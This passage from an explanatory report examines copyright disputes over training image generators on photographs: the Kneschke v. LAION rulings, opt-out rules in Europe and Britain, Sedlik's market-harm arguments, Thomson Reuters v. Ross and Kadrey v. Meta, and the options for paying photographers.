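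Robert Kneschke's suit against LAION tested the rule. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of one of his photographs from a stock agency's website while building a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke asked the court to order LAION to stop copying his work.

The Hamburg court ruled against the photographer in September 2024 under the research exception. A lawyer quoted in PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) said photographers might find this troubling, since the court had seemed willing to accept that he had opted out. The judges had suggested that modern software could read an objection written in plain language.

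The appeal court also ruled against him in December 2025, and it was less receptive to the objection. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), it held that both exceptions covered the download and that the reservation had no effect, because Kneschke hadn't shown that software could read the agency's plain-language terms in 2021.

The Data Mining property didn't exist in 2021, so he couldn't have used it. Anyone whose pictures developers copied before September 2023 is in the same position, and adding an objection now doesn't affect copies already made. This is a serious weakness of opt-out rules for AI training, because developers had collected billions of pictures before most photographers had heard of the technology.

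Courts elsewhere in Europe disagree about what counts as a machine-readable objection. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* contrasts a 2024 Amsterdam ruling, which required an objection that automated systems could detect and process in practice, with a 2025 Danish ruling, which accepted a prohibition in a website's published policy. Neither case was about AI training.

Kneschke then took his case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on September 3, 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge confirmed the download was a reproduction. The dispute is therefore over whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example. A decision is due on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), but the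 court may first refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

Even a final win for LAION wouldn't settle the question for commercial developers, because the case concerns only LAION's own download. A valid objection would still count against a company that makes its own copies if that company can't use the research exception.

The EU court may soon address training directly. In November 2026 one of its advisers gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing indicated that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He still discussed them and concluded that training involves reproduction, which agrees with Sedlik's first premise. But he saw no conflict between the data mining exception and owners' normal use of their works. The court often follows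 such opinions but doesn't have to.

### Britain after the consultation

When the British government opened its consultation in December 2024, it preferred an opt-out like the European one. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against it, and the government abandoned that position on March 18, 2026. Australia was considering a similar exemption that October, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

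Britain hasn't adopted a new opt-in law either. Its existing exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies photographs in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a license. This requirement is close to what IPTC and PLUS asked for, but photographers still have to find out that a company used their pictures and copied them in Britain.

The government has promised to help with the first of these problems. In a petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review of how creators control their work. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to the responsible minister to ask when that review would appear and which minister was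 now in charge of the policy (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

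## Market harm, existing licenses and payment

Sedlik told Congress that unlicensed training hurts photographers in two ways. It "usurps that market", meaning the market for licenses, because developers take for free pictures they would otherwise have had to pay for. It also makes photographers compete with "machine-made derivatives" of their own work, because clients who need a picture generate one instead of licensing a photograph or hiring a photographer. Both arguments fall under the fourth fair use factor.

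Sedlik put far more weight on licensing fees than on competition. In writing, he complained only about the market for licenses, and he added competition when he spoke. Representative Hank Johnson then asked how it felt to have his work used as the basis for a product that might compete with his own. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, Sedlik replied that photographers accept that technology will make great pictures easier to create. "That's not our concern here," he said, and he later gave Representative Lofgren much the same answer.

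So Sedlik's case rests on lost fees. He could still argue that AI generators compete with photographers, because he was complaining about software built from photographers' own pictures. But a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures would also take clients from photographers, and he didn't suggest that this would be unlawful.

The two musicians on his side worried more about competition. Irwin named market dilution as one of his three main issues, and Navarro said that music made from scraped songs competes with his work and even "supersedes" it.

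### Who was buying

Sedlik pointed Congress to three signs that a market for training licenses existed: artist reference licenses, stock agencies' sales to AI developers, and his own offers. He gave no prices and named no buyers.

The agency sales are the best evidence, and they had already begun when Sedlik testified. OpenAI had licensed pictures from the stock agency Shutterstock since 2021 to train its image generator DALL-E. Such sales grew quickly after his testimony. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple had signed deals with Shutterstock initially worth $25 million to $50 million each. Bloomberg later put Shutterstock's 2023 income from AI licensing at $104 million.

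These deals show that developers will pay for pictures, but they don't show that each photographer agreed to the sale. Adobe trained its Firefly generator largely on Adobe Stock images, relying on the agreements its contributors had already signed. It paid them a bonus but gave them no way to opt out. A photographer who joined an agency years earlier to sell pictures to magazines may not have had AI in mind.

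Sedlik's own offers are weaker evidence, since they show only that he wants to sell. A developer who needs hundreds of millions of pictures has little reason to negotiate with one photographer when an agency can deliver a whole library under one contract.

### Is training a kind of artist reference?

An illustrator might buy an artist reference license for a portrait of a musician to get the face and hands right in a poster. Sedlik argued that an AI system also refers to the creative expression in a photograph when it produces pictures, and that ingestion is therefore the same kind of use.

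The comparison is loose. The illustrator chooses a particular photograph and looks at it while making a particular poster. A developer trains a model on millions of photographs before anyone asks for a picture, and the finished model normally generates pictures without access to any photograph. A reference license also covers a limited number of new works, while a model can generate pictures indefinitely. A user who uploads a photograph to a generator and asks for a new version is much closer to the illustrator.

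The agency deals already show directly that developers buy training licenses. The comparison gives Sedlik's market a longer history, which can matter when a court asks whether a market is traditional.

Sedlik's suit against Kat Von D has not produced a ruling on what a reference license is worth, though the case seems like an obvious test of the question. HHR Art Law notes that Sedlik offers non-exclusive licenses for the Miles Davis portrait, and his lawyers at Glaser Weil say in *Ninth Circuit Accepts En Banc Review in Sedlik Copyright Case* that she used it both as reference material and as a stencil. The jury found that the tattoo wasn't substantially similar to the photograph, so it didn't need to decide whether she should have paid for a license.

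The verdict may hurt the market for these licenses. CLL's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict* describes the tattoo as "admittedly based on" the photograph, yet three appeals judges upheld the verdict. An artist who expects the same result has less reason to buy a license. The rehearing before a larger panel could change that. The panel heard argument on September 29, 2026, and the Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026) listed no decision as of November 1.

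### The circularity objection

When a developer trains on a photograph without paying, the photographer may say she lost a license fee, but the developer owed her that fee only if the training was not fair use, which is what the court has to decide. Nearly every fair use defendant could have paid for permission and didn't, so if the unpaid fee always counted as harm, the fourth fair use factor would nearly always favor the copyright owner.

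The Second Circuit faced this problem in *Texaco*, a case about photocopied journal articles. It counted only lost licensing fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". Publishers could already license photocopies through a clearinghouse, so their lost fees qualified. This approach gives Sedlik a good argument, because Shutterstock was selling training licenses before most people had heard of image generators.

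The same court later limited claims for lost license fees in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a ruling that could defeat Sedlik's argument. A publisher had printed small reproductions of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band after failing to agree on a fee with the posters' owner. The court held that the owner couldn't claim the lost fee, because the publisher's use was transformative and an owner can't control a transformative market just by offering to sell licenses in it. A court that finds AI training highly transformative may therefore disregard the agency deals, however many there are.

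Another difficulty is that cautious companies often pay for permission they may not need. In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007), the law professor James Gibson described how companies buy licenses to avoid lawsuits, courts then see a licensing market, and the owner's rights expand to match. Besides permission, agency customers get large, clean files with captions, and often signed releases from the people in the pictures. Some of Shutterstock's income is therefore payment for a service that a developer couldn't get by scraping.

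The deals still matter because developers often argue that licensing at the necessary scale is impossible, and the deals are good evidence against that for at least some of the pictures developers want.

### Rulings on lost fees and dilution

The Copyright Office accepted both kinds of harm in *Generative AI Training*, its pre-publication report of May 2025. The Office wrote that the fourth factor will weigh against unlicensed training where developers can get licenses that meet their needs, but may favor developers where they can't, because there is no working market to harm. By that reasoning, Sedlik's argument would be strong for an agency's catalog but weak for anonymous snapshots.

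The Office also endorsed the theory of market dilution, under which generated pictures can harm the market for a photograph without resembling it. It reasoned that the statute covers any effect on a work's market, and that AI systems produce material fast enough to flood the market for the works they were trained on. It admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Courts may consider the Office's views but don't have to follow them.

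Judge Vince Chhabria treated the two harms differently the following month in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors sued over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. He rejected the claim for lost training fees as circular. Judge Alsup had also just rejected that claim in *Bartz*. Alsup had dismissed the concern about dilution too, but Chhabria thought copyright owners would often win on it, because a model can produce endless competing books in a tiny fraction of the time a person needs.

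Meta won anyway, because the authors barely argued dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it. Chhabria stressed that his ruling covered only those 13 authors and didn't establish that Meta's training was lawful. He was also unimpressed by the warning that a ruling against developers would stop the technology. If the works were as necessary as the companies said, he wrote, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

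This is awkward for Sedlik because both judges refused to count the fees at the center of his case as harm, while Chhabria took seriously the competition that Sedlik told Congress was not photographers' main concern. A photographer suing today would do better to bring evidence about clients and sales. The economists Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam found that after a large online marketplace began to accept AI-generated pictures, the total number of pictures for sale rose sharply while the number of artists selling work made without AI fell. A photographer would still have to show how much of that decline came from unlicensed training, because licensed generators compete too.

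*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* went better for the copyright owner. Ross built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. A Ross contractor produced about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from opinions. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes. Ross then trained its software on the memos. Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a license because Ross was a competitor.

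In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, counted the lost training market in Thomson Reuters' favor, a finding very close to the one Sedlik's argument needs. He wrote that the effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough", a passage that the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) expected to influence later cases. It didn't matter to him whether Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own search tools, and he faulted Ross for not showing that such a market didn't exist or wouldn't be affected.

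The Third Circuit upheld the order in September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". When she summed up the decision, she relied on Ross's aim of competing directly with Westlaw and its use of the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She mentioned neither lost training fees nor dilution in that summary. An appeals court can affirm an order without adopting all of the trial judge's reasons, so Bibas's sentence about training data is not automatically the law of the circuit.

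In a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity argued that Ross directly substituted for Westlaw, destroyed a licensing market and diluted the market. Direct substitution was easy to see because Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

Ross's software showed users only passages from judicial opinions, which anybody may copy, and never the headnotes. Ross still lost, so a developer can harm a copyright owner's market with a product that doesn't reproduce the owner's work. This supports Sedlik's view that a court should look at the copying as well as the output.

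But Ross's software was not generative. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross competed with the copyright owner more directly than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. Image generators arguably fall in between. A client who wants a picture of a guitar for a brochure can buy one from a stock agency or generate one, so an image generator competes with the agency more directly than a chatbot competes with a novelist. According to Law360, copyright lawyers expect someone to test the court's reasoning in the pending AI suits almost immediately.

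### Three ways to pay

Direct payment gives a photographer the most control, because she can set her own price and refuse a buyer, but it is also the slowest option. An agent can sell many photographers' pictures at once but keeps a share of the money, and may have the right to sell without asking the photographers again.

For collective licensing, Sedlik named the American Society for Collective Rights Licensing, which distributes money to American photographers and illustrators. Most of that money is collected abroad, for example from photocopying fees. The society could negotiate one license with a developer on behalf of its members and divide the payment among them. It would need records of who owns each work, which embedded metadata could help supply.

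A collecting society can normally license only its members' work. Some countries allow extended collective licensing, which lets a society that represents enough owners license non-members' work too, usually with a chance to opt out. The Copyright Office preferred to let voluntary deals develop, and thought Congress might consider extended collective licensing in particular fields if those deals failed there. Sedlik told the subcommittee that protection "can't be an opt-out", so he would have trouble accepting such a system.

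### The two-cent check

Callison-Burch told Representative Ross that dividing any payment among so many works would mean that "everyone gets a check for two cents". She answered that the music industry already makes such small payments. He replied that music involves far fewer works.

If developers paid $100 million into a hypothetical fund for the 5.85 billion images listed in LAION's largest dataset, and the money were split equally among the images, each would earn about 1.7 cents. A photographer with 3,000 pictures in the dataset would get about $51.

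Callison-Burch's figure is therefore about right per image, but the payments would go to people. Fifty-one dollars is still very little for a photographer earning $20,000 to $40,000 a year. Paying that photographer $1,000 would require a fund of $1.95 billion.

Negotiated prices vary much more. Reuters reported several in April 2024. The picture library Freepik had licensed most of its 200 million images to two technology companies for 2 to 4 cents each. Photobucket, an old photo-hosting site, was discussing rates between 5 cents and $1. Defined.ai, which sells training data, said buyers were generally willing to pay $1 to $2. The table applies these prices to the same photographer and the same dataset, before any agent takes a share.

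| Price per image | 3,000 photographs | 5.85 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 cents (illustration) | $51 | $100 million |
| 2 to 4 cents (Freepik) | $60 to $120 | $117 million to $234 million |
| 5 cents to $1 (Photobucket) | $150 to $3,000 | $293 million to $5.85 billion |
| $1 to $2 (Defined.ai) | $3,000 to $6,000 | $5.85 billion to $11.7 billion |

Freepik's price shows that two cents can be a real market rate. At Defined.ai's prices the photographer earns a useful sum, but a developer would be unlikely to pay that much for billions of web images, many of which are logos, product shots and near-duplicates. It would buy fewer and better pictures. These prices are more than two years old, and a deal for a selected set is weak evidence of what a developer would pay for everything on the web.

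The money could also be split unequally. If professional photographs made up 1% of the dataset and the whole $100 million went to the people who took them, each photograph would earn about $1.71, and the photographer with 3,000 would get about $5,100. Somebody would have to decide which pictures count as professional, and everyone else would get nothing.

### Why nobody can measure one photograph's share

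Paying photographers according to how much their work contributed to each generated picture would be difficult, though it would seem fairer, because that contribution is hard to measure. In principle, a developer could train the model twice, once with a given photograph and once without it, and compare the results. Doing so for every image in LAION's dataset would take billions of training runs, and the difference would usually be too small to tell apart from the random variation between two runs on identical data.

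A picture's contribution also depends on what else is in the dataset. If a dataset has 500 similar portraits of B.B. King, removing any one of them barely changes the model, so each seems worthless by this test, but removing all 500 might leave the model unable to draw him. The individual contributions don't add up to the value of the group, and no method of dividing that value is obviously correct.

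Researchers have developed estimates that require less computation, and some companies use them. Bria, which trains image generators on licensed pictures, pays its suppliers based on its own calculation of how much their pictures influenced each output. Such a formula can be a reasonable basis for a contract if both sides accept it, but it is an estimate, and different methods can rank the same photographs differently.

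Sedlik wanted developers to pay for ingesting images, which wouldn't require tracing outputs to particular works because a developer can count the pictures it copies. Stock agencies already sell training data by the image or by the library without tracing outputs. Callison-Burch told Lofgren that companies might voluntarily buy licenses for images and songs, though he doubted that a scheme like the one Congress created for music streaming in 2018 would be easy to build.

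### Compulsory licenses and a levy

A compulsory license would spare developers from negotiating with millions of owners, but Navarro rejected it for AI. He already works under such licenses in music, where the law lets another singer record one of his songs at a set rate, and he gets paid for that use. Scraping does not tie payment to use, and the result may replace him. He also wanted to approve or refuse particular uses, but was willing to accept blanket licenses, which cover a whole catalog at once, as long as he could opt out.

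The Dutch law professor Martin Senftleben proposed a levy as an alternative in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023). Providers of generative AI would pay it on systems whose output can replace human work, and collecting societies would use the money to support artists. Several European countries already charge similar levies on copying equipment, because nobody can track what each buyer copies. A levy would avoid having to measure each photograph's share, and providers would owe it even if training were lawful.

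However, a levy on output compensates artists for competition, while Sedlik mainly wanted payment for copying. The fund might benefit a photographer whose pictures no developer had used and pay nothing directly to one whose pictures were in every dataset. Neither photographer could refuse to have their pictures used in training.
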